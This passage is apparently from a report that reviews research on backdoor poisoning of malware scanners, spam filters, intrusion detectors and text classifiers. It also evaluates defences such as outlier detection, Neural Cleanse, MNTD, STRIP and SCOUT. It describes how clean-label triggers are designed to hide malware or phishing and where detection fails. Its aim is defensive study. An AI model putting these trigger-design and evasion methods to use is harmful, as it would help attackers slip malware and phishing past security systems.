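The attacker always knew which features the scanner used, but did not need the scanner itself or all of its training data. A trigger of 16 freely chosen features, designed on the neural network, lowered LightGBM's recognition of triggered malware by about 82 percentage points. Designing a trigger with only a fifth of the training data changed the result by about 4 points. Combining the restrictions weakened the attack more. An attacker limited to the 17 changeable features, a different model, a fifth of the data and a blended trigger lowered recognition by only 11 points with 1 percent poisoning, and by 40 points with 4 percent, or 24,000 files.

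The attack also worked on PDF files, a common type of email attachment. Severi and colleagues tested it on a random forest, using 10,000 PDFs, half of them malicious. With 1.5 percent poisoning, the scanner recognised an average of 21 percent of the triggered malware, although results varied widely at lower rates. For Android apps, they only added entries to the list of permissions and hardware that an app requests, which does not affect how the app works. At 2 percent poisoning, a linear model still recognised 43 percent of the triggered malware.

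### Newer programs and better-chosen files

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, repeated the attack on two later editions of EMBER, from 2018 and 2024, using only 64-bit Windows programs from the 2024 edition. They trained LightGBM scanners on a fifth of the labelled training files and restricted the triggers to 17 changeable features in the older edition and 19 in the newer one. They counted a success only if the untampered scanner caught the triggered malware and the poisoned scanner let it pass, which excludes cases where the trigger alone was enough to evade detection.

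They also varied which harmless files carried the trigger, picking them either at random or for their resemblance to malware. The model should learn the trigger better from malware-like files, for the same reason as with the botnet-like connections in the network experiment. The table shows average success rates over three runs with 1 percent poisoning.

| Trigger | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
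|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | 77.7% | 97.9% | 15.7% | 99.1% |
| Weak-value | 69.7% | 98.9% | 15.4% | 99.0% |
| Blended | 46.9% | 86.9% | 7.2% | 72.3% |

An attacker who poisoned arbitrary harmless files would mostly have failed on the newer programs. Utomo and colleagues do not explain why these files worked so much better in the 2018 data. The newer scanner was slightly more accurate, so it may have needed the trigger less to classify ordinary harmless files correctly. But the two editions also differ in their features and types of program.

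With malware-like files, backdoors became much easier to conceal. One of the new triggers combined weak values that tend to occur together in harmless files. It succeeded 98.9 percent of the time on the 2024 data, and a standard outlier test found only about 10 percent of its poisoned files. The same test found all of the files carrying the rare-value trigger. On the 2018 data, the new trigger's success rate averaged 79 percent and varied widely between runs. Utomo and colleagues changed only the numbers that describe the files, so they did not test whether real programs could carry these triggers and still work.

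An attacker may not have enough harmless files that resemble malware. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their own by changing real harmless programs until a scanner rated them as probably malicious. This is evasion in reverse, applied to training files. They then added the trigger, and put the new bytes in parts of each program that should not affect how it runs.

Xin and colleagues attacked scanners that read a file's raw bytes rather than a list of features. The victim updated an existing scanner with 32,000 new files, 320 of them poisoned. Against the MalConv scanner, the trigger alone succeeded 5.5 percent of the time. With the altered programs, the success rate averaged 73 or 65 percent over five runs, depending on where the extra bytes went. Xin and colleagues summarise the result as over 90 percent, which matches some of their individual runs and their tests with other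 trigger designs better than it matches these averages.

A later version of the scanner, MalConvGCG, resisted much better. The success rate rose only from 10 to 14 percent, which is less than the usual variation between runs. But when Xin and colleagues combined their method with a specially designed trigger from an earlier study, the success rate rose from 65 to more than 99 percent.

A clean-label attack could easily fail if it makes harmless programs look malicious, because antivirus engines might label them as malware. Xin and colleagues tested this with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many engines. They submitted 100 poisoned programs made starting from random bytes and 100 made starting from fragments of real malware. At least five engines flagged 1 percent of the first group and 97 percent of the second. The random-byte result suggests that an attacker can mislead one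 scanner about a harmless program without misleading the engines that label it.

The changed programs may no longer run. Xin and colleagues checked that software could read 1,000 programs of each kind as valid Windows files, but did not run them. Severi and colleagues' sandbox test suggests that this check is too weak, although their changes affected different parts of the files. The method also needs up to 1,000 scores from the scanner for each altered program, or up to 320,000 for the 320 poisoned files. A scanner that reports only "malicious" or "harmless" would not provide these scores.

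### Protecting only one malware family

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a selective backdoor, whose trigger hides only malware from the attacker's own family, a group of programs with similar code. A ransomware group, for example, gains nothing from hiding other criminals' malware. The researchers also expected a narrower backdoor to leave fewer traces in the model, and the detection methods they tried largely missed it.

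The attack is named after a puzzle because it combines two pieces. One is the set of characteristics that malware by the same author tends to share, and the other is the trigger. The attacker wants the scanner to call a file harmless only when both are present.

In the simplest case, which malware families a trigger hides could depend on how suspicious each family already looks. If the trigger shifts a file's log-odds score 6 units towards harmless, it will hide malware that scores +5 but not +9. A neural network can also learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless only when certain other features are present.

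Yang and colleagues searched for a trigger by poisoning a scanner of their own, alternating between adjusting the trigger and retraining the scanner. They penalised a trigger if the scanner caught the attacker's malware, let other malware pass, or flagged harmless apps. A further penalty kept the trigger small. They gave the first penalty five times the weight of the second and third, since an attacker can tolerate hiding some other malware by accident. The attacker then adds the finished trigger to harmless apps only, which keeps the attack clean-label.

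The data consisted of 134,759 harmless Android apps and 14,775 malicious ones from 400 malware families, all from 2015 and 2016. The scanner was a neural network that used 10,000 features, each recording whether an app had a certain property. Yang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1 percent of the training set, or about 100 apps. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes another attack that protected selected malware, hiding over 80 percent of it from a simpler model, but with 15 percent of the training data poisoned.

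Yang and colleagues tested ten malware families, counting only malware that the untampered scanner classified correctly. The triggers hid 74 to 98 percent of the malware in the attacker's own family, and above 90 percent for six of the ten families. The same triggers also hid 9 to 66 percent of other malware. The scanner's F1 score on ordinary apps stayed within 0.003 of its original 0.926.

The triggers were least selective for families that resembled other malware. The trigger for the Cussul family hid 92 percent of its apps, but also 66 percent of malware from other families. Airpush, the largest family tested, had the lowest success rate, probably because its apps contained many suspicious features that a small trigger could not outweigh. Yang and colleagues raised Airpush's success rate from 74 to 91 percent by changing the penalties, but the share of other malware that the trigger hid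 rose from 12 to 42 percent, which could make the backdoor easier to notice.

In the main experiment, the scanner had not trained on untriggered malware from the protected family. This favours the attacker, since security companies may already have older versions of that malware. Yang and colleagues therefore added about two-thirds of the family's apps to the training data, without the trigger and correctly labelled as malicious. The attack still succeeded at least 88 percent of the time for the three families they tested.

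To put the triggers into real apps, they collected working pieces of code from harmless ones. Inserting a piece gives an app the desired feature but often adds others. Their tool found suitable pieces for only 2,171 of the 10,000 features, so they searched for new triggers among those. They also included the extra features in the test. The table compares the results for three families.

| Family | Own malware hidden, any features | Own malware hidden, insertable code | Other malware hidden, any features | Other malware hidden, insertable code |
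|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 97.9% | 92.5% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 92.7% | 79.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 95.4% | 92.0% | 50.0% | 41.8% |

The attacks lost between 3 and 14 percentage points, far less than Severi and colleagues' attack lost when they restricted it to 17 features. Yang and colleagues had many more usable features and did not require each one to change independently. Leadbolt lost the most, probably because its trigger shrank from 18 features to 6. Tencentprotect's trigger grew from 23 features to 53, partly through side effects. An average app in the collection had only about 50 features, so a trigger that large could roughly double its feature count.

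## Why a planted backdoor is hard to detect

A defender can look for a backdoor in a model's test results, in its training data, in the model itself, and in the emails or files it classifies once it is in use. Test results reveal almost nothing. The other checks have exposed backdoors in experiments, but mostly when the trigger was crude or the defender already knew something about it.

### Accuracy tests

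Companies usually test a model on correctly labeled examples. A backdoored model behaves like an untampered one unless the trigger is present, so a test set of any size will miss the backdoor if none of its examples contain the trigger. When Severi and colleagues poisoned their LightGBM malware scanner, its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, and its false alarm rate changed just as little.

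Testing on a held-back part of the training mail does not reveal the backdoor, even if that part includes poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker got phishing emails with the phrase "per the Thornbury schedule" labelled as ham. The backdoored filter classifies them as ham, and the test counts this as correct because it matches the false labels. A filter without the backdoor would classify them as spam and score slightly worse. If the poisoned examples are harmless newsletters with correct labels, both filters classify them correctly, so these examples don't help tell the filters apart.

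The tester could instead add possible triggers to known phishing emails and see whether any of the emails get through. This is practical for single words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 phishing emails, the filter has to make two million classifications, which takes about half an hour at 1,000 a second. But the same vocabulary gives 10,000^5, or 10^20, possible five-word phrases. Trying each phrase in just one email, at a million phrases a second, would take about three million years.

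The tester may not need to find the whole phrase, because a model often learns only part of it, as Lelle's models did with "RFC" and "per". But the search would miss an invented name like "Thornbury" if it was not in the tester's vocabulary. It would also turn up words that nobody planted, such as "deposition" at the law firm, and the tester would have to find out where each one's influence came from.

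Accuracy tests are more likely to reveal a backdoor when the poisoning also makes the model perform worse on inputs without the trigger. Walita and colleagues' backdoored detector missed noticeably more attacks even without the trigger, so replaying known attacks could have exposed it. Most of the other backdoors reduced ordinary performance far less.

### Searching the training data

Poisoned examples usually remain in the training data, where a defender can search for them without knowing the trigger. The defender can look for examples that differ from all the others, or for a group of examples that are suspiciously alike because they all contain the same trigger.

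Severi and colleagues tried three methods on their malware data, including Isolation Forest and HDBSCAN. Isolation Forest, a standard tool for finding outliers, repeatedly picks a random feature and splits the files at a random value of it. Unusual files tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. HDBSCAN is a clustering method that finds dense groups of similar files. The defender then removes files from the groups based on how tight the groups are.

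The third method, spectral signatures, treats each file as a point in space with one coordinate per feature. It finds the line along which the points are most spread out and removes the files that lie furthest along it. The idea is that a trigger moves all the poisoned files in the same direction and so creates the spread. If a share ε of the files is poisoned and the trigger moves them a distance Δ, the extra variance in that direction is

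ε · (1 − ε) · Δ²

If 2 percent of the files are poisoned and their average is a distance of 5 from that of the ordinary files, they add 0.49 to the variance in the trigger's direction. If ordinary files have a variance of 1 in every direction, the trigger's direction stands out with a variance of 1.49. But if ordinary files have a variance of 4 in some other direction, perhaps because large installers differ from small utilities, a method that looks for the direction of greatest variance picks that one instead and removes the wrong files.

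In the experiment, the defender had a small set of trusted files and knew that the attacker would choose influential features, so the search covered only the 32 most important features. The attacker had added a trigger to 6,000 harmless files, using the 17 features that can be changed in real Windows programs. The LightGBM scanner's training data also contained about 300,000 ordinary harmless files. The table shows how many files each method removed from that data.

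| Method | Poisoned files removed, rare-value trigger | Weak-value trigger | Blended trigger | Ordinary harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 6,000 | 204 | 8,927 to 11,480 |
| HDBSCAN clustering | 3,825 | 3,372 | 1,607 | 93,430 to 115,282 |
| Spectral signatures | 962 | 961 | 328 | about 45,000 |

Isolation Forest removed every poisoned file with a rare-value or weak-value trigger, along with nearly 4 percent of the ordinary harmless files. After retraining, the scanner recognised 99 percent of the triggered malware. With the blended trigger, Isolation Forest removed 204 poisoned files and 8,927 ordinary ones, about 3 percent of each, which is little better than removing files at random.

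Spectral signatures did little better than chance even with the cruder triggers. The researchers set the method to remove 15 percent of the files, and it removed 16 percent of the poisoned ones with the cruder triggers and only 5 percent with the blended trigger. Clustering was better than chance on the cruder triggers, but it discarded about a third of the harmless software. In one test on the neural network, clustering removed half of the poisoned files and 46 percent of the ordinary harmless ones, so the poisoned share of the harmless files hardly fell, and the retrained scanner recognised slightly less triggered malware than before.

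Isolation Forest worked well only when it examined the right features. When it used all 2,351 features, it found only about 1 percent of the poisoned files. It found none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5 percent of the poisoned PDFs. Two signature-based antivirus products, ESET and Norton, flagged none of the harmless Windows programs that carried a trigger, so the labelling process would probably not have exposed them either.

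The blended trigger was well hidden but weak. The later trigger from Utomo and colleagues was also well hidden, and it was effective, at least in tests that did not alter real programs.

A company may also be able to find crude triggers by running new training files through its previous scanner and inspecting those that it flags despite their harmless label. When the attacker could change any feature, an untampered neural network often flagged as malicious nearly all the harmless files with a rare-value or weak-value trigger. At its usual false-alarm rate of 0.67 percent, that network would also flag about 2,000 of 300,000 ordinary harmless files. Severi and colleagues did not test this as a defence. It would fail if the older scanner had the same backdoor, or against the blended trigger, which changed the network's accuracy on harmless files by only about 0.3 percentage points.

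Outlier tests would have similar trouble with email. Fifty newsletters that all contain the same five invented names form an unusual group, but so do the emails about a new customer or project. A defender who discarded every such group would remove much of the legitimate mail that is most important for training the filter.

### Clustering a network's internal signals

A neural network might process poisoned and ordinary examples differently even when they look alike and get the same label. Activation clustering tries to find this difference. It records the activations, or signal strengths, in the last hidden layer for all examples with the same label, then divides the examples into two groups by their activations. A group that is much smaller than the other, or clearly separated from it, may contain poisoned examples.

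Yang and colleagues tested whether clustering could detect *Jigsaw Puzzle*, their backdoor that mainly hides the attacker's own malware family. They used a common implementation that splits each class of training examples into two groups and flags the class as poisoned if one group contains less than 35 percent of the examples. It would have flagged the harmless apps in two of three poisoned training sets, but also in two of three clean ones. It would also have flagged the malware in every set, although none of it was poisoned, because the malware always split into groups of 4 and 96 percent.

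Only 0.1 percent of the harmless apps contained the trigger, so a group with 30 percent of the apps reflects ordinary differences between apps much more than it reflects poisoning. Yang and colleagues note that the method relies on examples with the same label being fairly uniform, which is not true of software. It also relies on poisoned examples having false labels, but theirs were labeled correctly.

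Chathoth and Lee tested activation clustering on their network backdoor, whose trigger is a short burst of packets. They took traffic that the backdoored model had classified as benign, including attacks with the trigger, and clustered it into two groups. Attacks with the trigger appeared in both groups, so the method did not isolate them. It had more evidence in this test than a defender searching the training data would have, because the attacker poisoned only benign traffic and the training data therefore contained no attacks with the trigger.

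Chathoth and Lee also measured how well separated the groups were, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.62 for two groups and 0.73 for three. They take this as evidence that the method failed, but benign traffic from several kinds of devices could form three groups by itself. The mixing of attacks and benign traffic is more convincing evidence of failure. But they first compressed the activations with t-SNE, a visualisation tool that can distort distances, so clustering the original activations might give a different result.

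### Reconstructing the trigger

A company that downloads or buys a finished model may not have the training data. It can still examine the model, for example by searching for the trigger. For each answer the model can give, a program called Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that produces that answer on all inputs. If nine of an image classifier's ten classes require changes to a large part of the picture and the tenth requires only a small square in the corner, that square is a likely trigger.

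Malware scanners and email filters usually sort inputs into only two classes. If moving inputs into one class takes changes to 21 features and moving them into the other takes changes to 6, there are no other classes to compare with to tell which number is unusual. The numbers can also differ without a backdoor, because making harmless software look suspicious may be easier than the reverse.

Yang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to their Android scanner after consulting Neural Cleanse's developers. In untampered scanners, it found patterns of 21 features that made almost any malware look harmless. In three backdoored scanners, it found patterns of 20, 22 and 28 features. The planted triggers had 18 to 23 features, about as many as the patterns in the untampered scanners, so a pattern's size did not show whether someone had planted it. The patterns in the untampered scanners are examples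 of Gao and colleagues' "ghost" backdoors.

Neural Cleanse normally flags the class that inputs can be pushed into with the smallest change. It needed only 6 to 8 features to make harmless apps look malicious, so it would have flagged the malicious class, although the planted backdoors made malware look harmless. A selective trigger is also a problem for Neural Cleanse, which looks for a change that works on every input, because the attacker's trigger only needs to work on one malware family.

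### Training a detector on other models

Another method, MNTD, learns to recognise backdoored models from examples. The defender trains many small "shadow" models, some on clean data and others with randomly chosen backdoors. The defender then trains a classifier to distinguish the clean models from the backdoored ones by their outputs on a shared set of inputs. Those inputs can also be tuned during training to make the outputs more informative. The defender does not need to guess the attacker's exact trigger, as long as the random backdoors affect a model's outputs in similar ways to the attacker's.

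Yang and colleagues trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models, then tested MNTD on new models. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over repeated runs of the MNTD version that adjusts its inputs.

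| Backdoor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Blended trigger of Severi and colleagues, Windows programs | 0.919 |
| Trigger made of strongly harmless features, Android apps | 0.960 |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, three malware families | 0.518 to 0.545 |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle* using insertable code | 0.514 to 0.524 |
| Same backdoors, with the detector knowing which features had insertable code | 0.476 to 0.515 |

MNTD's AUC of 0.919 is impressive because data searches had largely failed to find the blended trigger. But Yang and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 4 percent, four times the rate in the data-search tests, which probably left a stronger trace. They also gave MNTD the list of 35 features an attacker could change. From the AUC alone, a company with a single scanner cannot work out what suspicion score should worry it, or how often an untampered scanner would reach that score.

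MNTD did hardly better than guessing against *Jigsaw Puzzle*. Yang and colleagues think this is mainly because the selective backdoor affects fewer inputs, which leaves less to detect. Their results suggest this is only part of the reason. The trigger for the Tencentprotect family also hid half of all other malware, yet MNTD did no better on it (0.533) than on the much more selective trigger for Leadbolt (0.545). Cussul's trigger hid two-thirds of other malware and also evaded detection.

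The *Jigsaw Puzzle* models also had a much lower poisoning rate, between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Their triggers could use any of 10,000 features, whereas the trigger in the Android comparison was drawn from features that strongly suggest harmless software. MNTD was trained on random triggers of the same kind. A fairer test of selectivity would have used an unselective trigger with the same poisoning rate and range of features.

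A defender could search for a separate backdoor in each malware family. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could then divide a family into smaller groups and give each its own trigger. Their dataset already had 400 families, so the search would take a lot of computation even if no family were divided.

### Measuring what each feature contributes

A defender who has both the model and the poisoned data can examine which features produce the model's answers. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) did this with a network intrusion detector in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*.

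Their method works on neural networks whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones. For any one input, such a network behaves like a weighted sum of the features. If feature *j* of input *i* has the value x_ij and the weight β_ij, its contribution to the answer is

φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij

The weights can differ between inputs because different inputs activate different parts of the network. When a trigger determines the answer, the feature containing the trigger should make a similar, large contribution every time. Høyheim and colleagues therefore cluster the inputs by their contributions, treat the largest cluster as normal, and look for features whose average contribution differs most in the other clusters. An analyst then examines the values of those features.

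Høyheim and colleagues used data from simulated attacks on a small company's network, with about 1.9 million flows, about 60,000 of them malicious. The trigger was a maximum time-to-live value of 66, whereas ordinary flows had values from 62 to 64. They put the trigger into 1 percent of the data and changed the label of every malicious flow that carried it to "benign". The resulting model caught 91 percent of malicious flows without the trigger, but only 5 percent of those with it.

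The method divided the flows that the model classified as benign into two main clusters. All 3,233 flows in one cluster had a maximum time-to-live of 66, compared with only three of the 38,642 in the other. Maximum time-to-live was also the feature whose contribution differed most between the clusters, so an analyst would have known to examine it.

A second trigger combined a maximum of 66 with a minimum of 61. One cluster again contained only triggered flows, 3,143 of them, but another 430 triggered flows were grouped with normal ones. The difference in contributions was also smaller, which Høyheim and colleagues take as a sign that the method may be weaker against triggers that use several features.

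These triggers were easy to find. Ordinary flows never had a maximum of 66, so an analyst who counted the values in the training data would have seen it at once. Triggered flows also made up about 8 percent of the flows in the two clusters, compared with 1 percent of the training data. A harder test would use a combination of ordinary values, correct labels and fewer triggered flows.

The method also needs data that contain the trigger. A company can use it on its own training data if the poisoned examples are still in it, but not on a downloaded model that comes without them. Unlike several other defences, it does not require a separate set of trusted data. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish a backdoor from an accidental shortcut in the data, so an expert has to decide whether a suspicious feature has an innocent explanation. They tested the method on only one simulated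 dataset and did not compare it with others.

### Triggers that fit the subject

In text, a similar approach can measure the influence of each word. Many older defences look for words that seem out of place, which works well against triggers such as "cf". *SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) tested these defences on triggers that fit the subject of the text.

A trigger can be a word that would not look suspicious to a reader in an ordinary example. The word "fever" pushed a medical classifier towards diagnoses related to high blood pressure. The name of a fictional social media platform made texts about social media addiction look like the writing of a psychologically healthy person. In a medical chatbot, words about eyesight led the model to recommend a particular clinic.

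SCOUT, the defence that Afane and colleagues propose, first trains a temporary model on part of the suspect data. For every word in the training texts that carry the attacker's chosen label, it then calculates

influence of the word = score with the word − score without it

The score shows how strongly the temporary model favours that label. SCOUT averages each word's influence across the texts that contain it and have that label, and treats the words with the highest averages as possible triggers. It removes the texts that contain these words, discards the temporary model and trains the final one on the remaining data.

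The defender has to know which label the attacker wants. This is hard to guess when the labels are 22 medical conditions, but easy for a spam filter, because a phisher wants the email labeled "ham" (legitimate). The extra model increased training time by 19 to 32 percent.

In these tests, searching for odd words worked much less well when the trigger was plausible. ONION, an older defence, looks for words that make a text less natural. In small language models that classified film reviews, it reduced the success rate of attacks using nonsense fragments from 100 to 5 percent, but that of attacks using the fictional platform name only from 100 to 76 percent. SCOUT reduced the rates to 8 and 25 percent, respectively.

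With SCOUT in place, the attacks still succeeded 25 to 44 percent of the time across the two medical classification tasks and three models, compared with 69 to 100 percent without a defence. At least one other defence did better than SCOUT in two of the six cases, although Afane and colleagues write that SCOUT consistently outperformed the others. They do not report how often an untampered model made the same mistakes, so some of the remaining successes may be ordinary errors.

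In a law firm's mail, SCOUT would probably give "deposition" a high influence as well, and removing every legitimate email that contains the word would damage the filter. SCOUT might also miss a trigger made of two common words. If "invoice" and "schedule" had a strong effect only together, the many ordinary emails containing just one of them would lower both words' average influence.

SCOUT ignores words below a minimum frequency, because a word has to occur often enough for its average influence to be reliable. SCOUT was tested at poisoning rates of 5 to 10 percent, but many of the malware backdoors needed only 1 percent of the training data or less. The published results therefore don't show whether SCOUT could find a trigger that rare.

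### Watching the model in use

Once an attacker uses a backdoor, the trigger appears in real mail, but the phishing email raises no alert because the filter has classified it as harmless and delivered it. Someone expecting an invoice will soon complain if the filter blocks it, but a delivered phishing email is discovered only if a recipient recognises it or somebody traces later damage back to it.

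A single miss also looks like an ordinary error. Suppose a company receives 2,000 phishing emails a month and its filter normally delivers 5 percent of them, or 100. That number might easily vary by 10 in either direction by chance. If an attacker sends three more phishing emails containing the trigger and all three get through, the expected total rises only to 103. If recipients report one in ten delivered phishing emails, the company can expect ten reports in a normal month, and the attack adds less than one on average.

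A larger campaign is easier to notice. If the attacker sends 200 phishing emails and 190 get through, the expected number of reports rises from 10 to 29. The emails also share the trigger phrase, which investigators could find by comparing them. The attacker can reuse the trigger, but each use gives the company another chance to identify it.

Some defences check every input as it arrives. One of them, STRIP, mixes the input with many clean ones to see whether the model's answer keeps changing. The answers should vary if the input is clean, but a trigger may force the same answer nearly every time. Yang and colleagues tested this on Android apps by combining each app's features with those of 100 others.

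Against an unselective backdoor, STRIP had an AUC of 0.801. It missed 34 percent of the triggered apps when allowed to flag 15 percent of clean apps by mistake, and 97 percent when allowed to flag only 3 percent. Against *Jigsaw Puzzle*, its AUC was below 0.5, and it missed at least 88 percent of triggered apps even at the 15 percent false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues suggest that STRIP suits images better, because combining the features of two apps can produce something unlike any real app and make the scanner's answers unpredictable.

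False alarms are a serious problem because so few inputs contain the trigger. If an email filter had the same error rates as STRIP against the unselective backdoor, and five of its 10,000 daily emails contained a trigger, it would flag about three of those five and about 1,500 ordinary emails, too many to inspect by hand.

X-GRAAD, the defence that Das and colleagues developed for language models, looks for a single dominant word. It calculates how much more attention the model gives each word than the average word, then multiplies this by how sensitive the model's answer is to that word. The highest result becomes the suspicion score for the whole text. The defender uses clean texts to set the threshold above which a text is flagged. If 95 percent of clean texts score below it, the method will flag about 5 percent of ordinary messages.

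A false alarm takes less work to handle here because the software changes a letter or two in the suspicious word and reclassifies the text, so no one has to read it. But Das and colleagues assume that the attacker uses short, rare words. A long quotation in a signature might spread its influence over several words, so that none gets a very high score.

After a user reports a phishing email and an investigator uses LIME to find a likely trigger, the investigator can retrain the filter without the training emails that contain that trigger. If the new filter blocks the reported message and the old one delivered it, those emails probably caused the error. But they may be genuine business mail that accidentally led the filter to associate the trigger with safe messages.

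### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Particular detection methods have failed so far, and a better one might succeed. But in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. An efficient test is roughly one that a computer can finish in a practical amount of time. Høyheim and colleagues cite this work as an argument that nobody can guarantee a model is free of backdoors.

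The proofs assume, as modern cryptography does, that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems. They also depend on what the customer can see.

One construction uses a digital signature, a mark that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. The trainer adds a signature check to a finished model. If an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it answers as before. A customer who can only submit inputs and observe the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the original and tampered models differ. This result assumes that secure signatures exist. A customer who can also read the model's internal workings might see the signature check.

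A backdoor triggered by a signature is also harder to steal than one triggered by a phrase. Anyone who sees a phishing email with "per the Thornbury schedule" can copy those words into another email, but seeing a valid signature on one input does not let them sign a different one.

Another construction remains undetectable even if the customer can inspect the entire model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a learning method that begins by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but follow a hidden pattern, then trains the model in the normal way. The attacker, who knows the pattern, can then change the model's answer by slightly altering an input. To detect the tampering, the customer would have to distinguish the altered numbers from random ones. The proof depends on the assumption that no efficient program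 can do this. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple neural network, using a different assumption of this kind.

In both constructions, the attacker controls part of the training process or the finished model. The attacker could be an outside firm that supplies a company with a ready-made filter. The training data can be completely clean, so searching it would not reveal the backdoor.

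An attacker who can only send emails to a company or submit files to a threat feed cannot add a signature check or choose the random numbers, and must rely on the company's own training to turn poisoned examples into a backdoor. The theorem does not show that such a backdoor is undetectable, and the attacker cannot remove the poisoned examples from the company's records afterwards.

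## Preventing and removing backdoors

A backdoor is easiest to stop before training, when the poisoned examples are still separate records that someone can delete. After training, the defender has to find out what the model learned from them, and most repair methods require information the defender may not have.

### Controls on training data

*AI Data Security*, a guidance sheet by security agencies on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), recommends tracking the origin of training data and protecting the data with digital signatures. A signature shows whether anyone has changed the stored examples or their labels since the company signed them, so it guards against tampering by an intruder or a dishonest contractor. It doesn't protect against a poisoned newsletter that arrived by email, because the company signs that along with everything else. Recording each message's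 sender, date and label source won't block the newsletter either, but an investigator who finds one poisoned message can use the records to remove others from the same source. Keeping these records doesn't slow a filter's learning. They are less useful for a threat feed, where the recorded origin may be an account opened the same day.

A cap on how many examples one source can contribute makes poisoning harder. In the Naive Bayes example, eleven emails with five invented names were enough to get a phishing email with a score of +12 past the filter. If the company trained on at most five messages per sender, the names would lower the score only to about +3, and the filter would still block the email. The attacker could get around this cap with three sender addresses, or with seven names instead of five. A safer rule would cap each organisation's contribution and count how many senders use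 a word, not how many messages contain it. Fifty newsletters from one sender would then count once, and the five names together would lower the score by only 3.5. These limits would also make the filter learn more slowly about legitimate senders who write a lot, such as a new customer whose product names nobody else uses.

User reports need a different control because they supply labels. Someone who controls a few mailboxes could mark phishing emails as "not spam" to put false labels into the training data. A reviewer who checks the reports before training would reject most of these, since the messages are visibly phishing. Delaying the use of reports helps even without a reviewer, because other recipients may report the same message in the meantime. Neither measure stops a harmless newsletter that contains a trigger, because a reviewer would correctly approve it as ham.

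Holding messages back for a week before training makes a filter slower to adapt to new campaigns. With weekly retraining, it would learn from a message within two weeks instead of one. The company could delay only the "not spam" reports, since a backdoor that gets phishing delivered needs examples with that label, and add new spam reports to the training data at once. The filter would still be open to the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, which uses messages labelled as spam, but that attack blocks so much ordinary mail that users would complain.

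A trusted reference set, whose origins and labels the company has checked itself, helps against the dictionary attack. If a newly trained filter does much worse on the set than the previous one, the company can keep using the old filter. This comparison doesn't detect backdoors, but the set is still useful against them because several repair methods need clean examples. Not every organisation has the time to check such examples, according to the review *Machine Learning Security Against Data Poisoning*. The set becomes outdated as quickly as the filter's other data, so the company has to keep adding to it.

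### Isolating suspicious clusters

In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) designed a method for cleaning training data without a trusted set. They tested it on the malware and botnet backdoors from Severi's earlier studies. They assumed that the attacker cannot choose labels, so all the poisoned examples are among those labelled benign. They also assumed that the trigger uses features that strongly influence the model.

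The method first uses a decision tree to find the most informative features, 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for Windows programs. It then clusters the examples labelled benign by these features alone, sometimes producing more than a thousand clusters. Poisoned examples have similar values in the trigger's features, so they tend to fall into a few small clusters.

Most small clusters are clean, however. To find the poisoned ones, the method assumes that the largest cluster is clean and trains a temporary model on it and all the malicious examples. It then calculates the model's average loss on each remaining cluster, which measures how far the model's answers are from the label "benign". Ordinary traffic that resembles the largest cluster has a low loss, while benign traffic with added botnet connections has a high loss because a model that hasn't learned the trigger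 classifies it as malicious. The method adds the 5 percent of clusters with the lowest loss to the training data, retrains the model and measures the loss again, repeating these steps until the training data includes 80 percent of the clusters.

The defender can delete the remaining clusters or "patch" them by overwriting their most informative features with values from accepted examples. The table shows the results for the gradient-boosting botnet detector against the trigger that copied real botnet connections.

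| Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, deletion | Attack success, patching | F1 score, deletion | F1 score, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 0.948 | 0.932 |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 0.954 | 0.934 |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0% | 9.3% | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 0.965 | 0.953 |

Deletion nearly eliminated the backdoor. But at two of the five rates, the detector's F1 score was below 0.88, probably because deletion also removed rare kinds of benign traffic. Patching helped at those two rates but did slightly worse than deletion at the others.

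The neural network did much worse after deletion, with an F1 score between 0.46 and 0.65 and false alarms on 0.8 to 1.6 percent of benign records. On a network with 100,000 benign records a day, the upper rate would produce 1,600 false alarms, compared with 40 for the gradient-boosting detector in its 1 percent test. Severi and colleagues claim that their method preserves a high F1 score, but the range they give in the main text, 0.86 to 0.97, fits only the gradient-boosting model, and the neural network's scores are in an appendix.

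A gentler version removes only clusters whose loss drops unusually sharply once the model trains on them. It kept the gradient-boosting detector's F1 score at about 0.97, but the attack still succeeded 30 to 53 percent of the time at poisoning rates of 0.5 percent and above.

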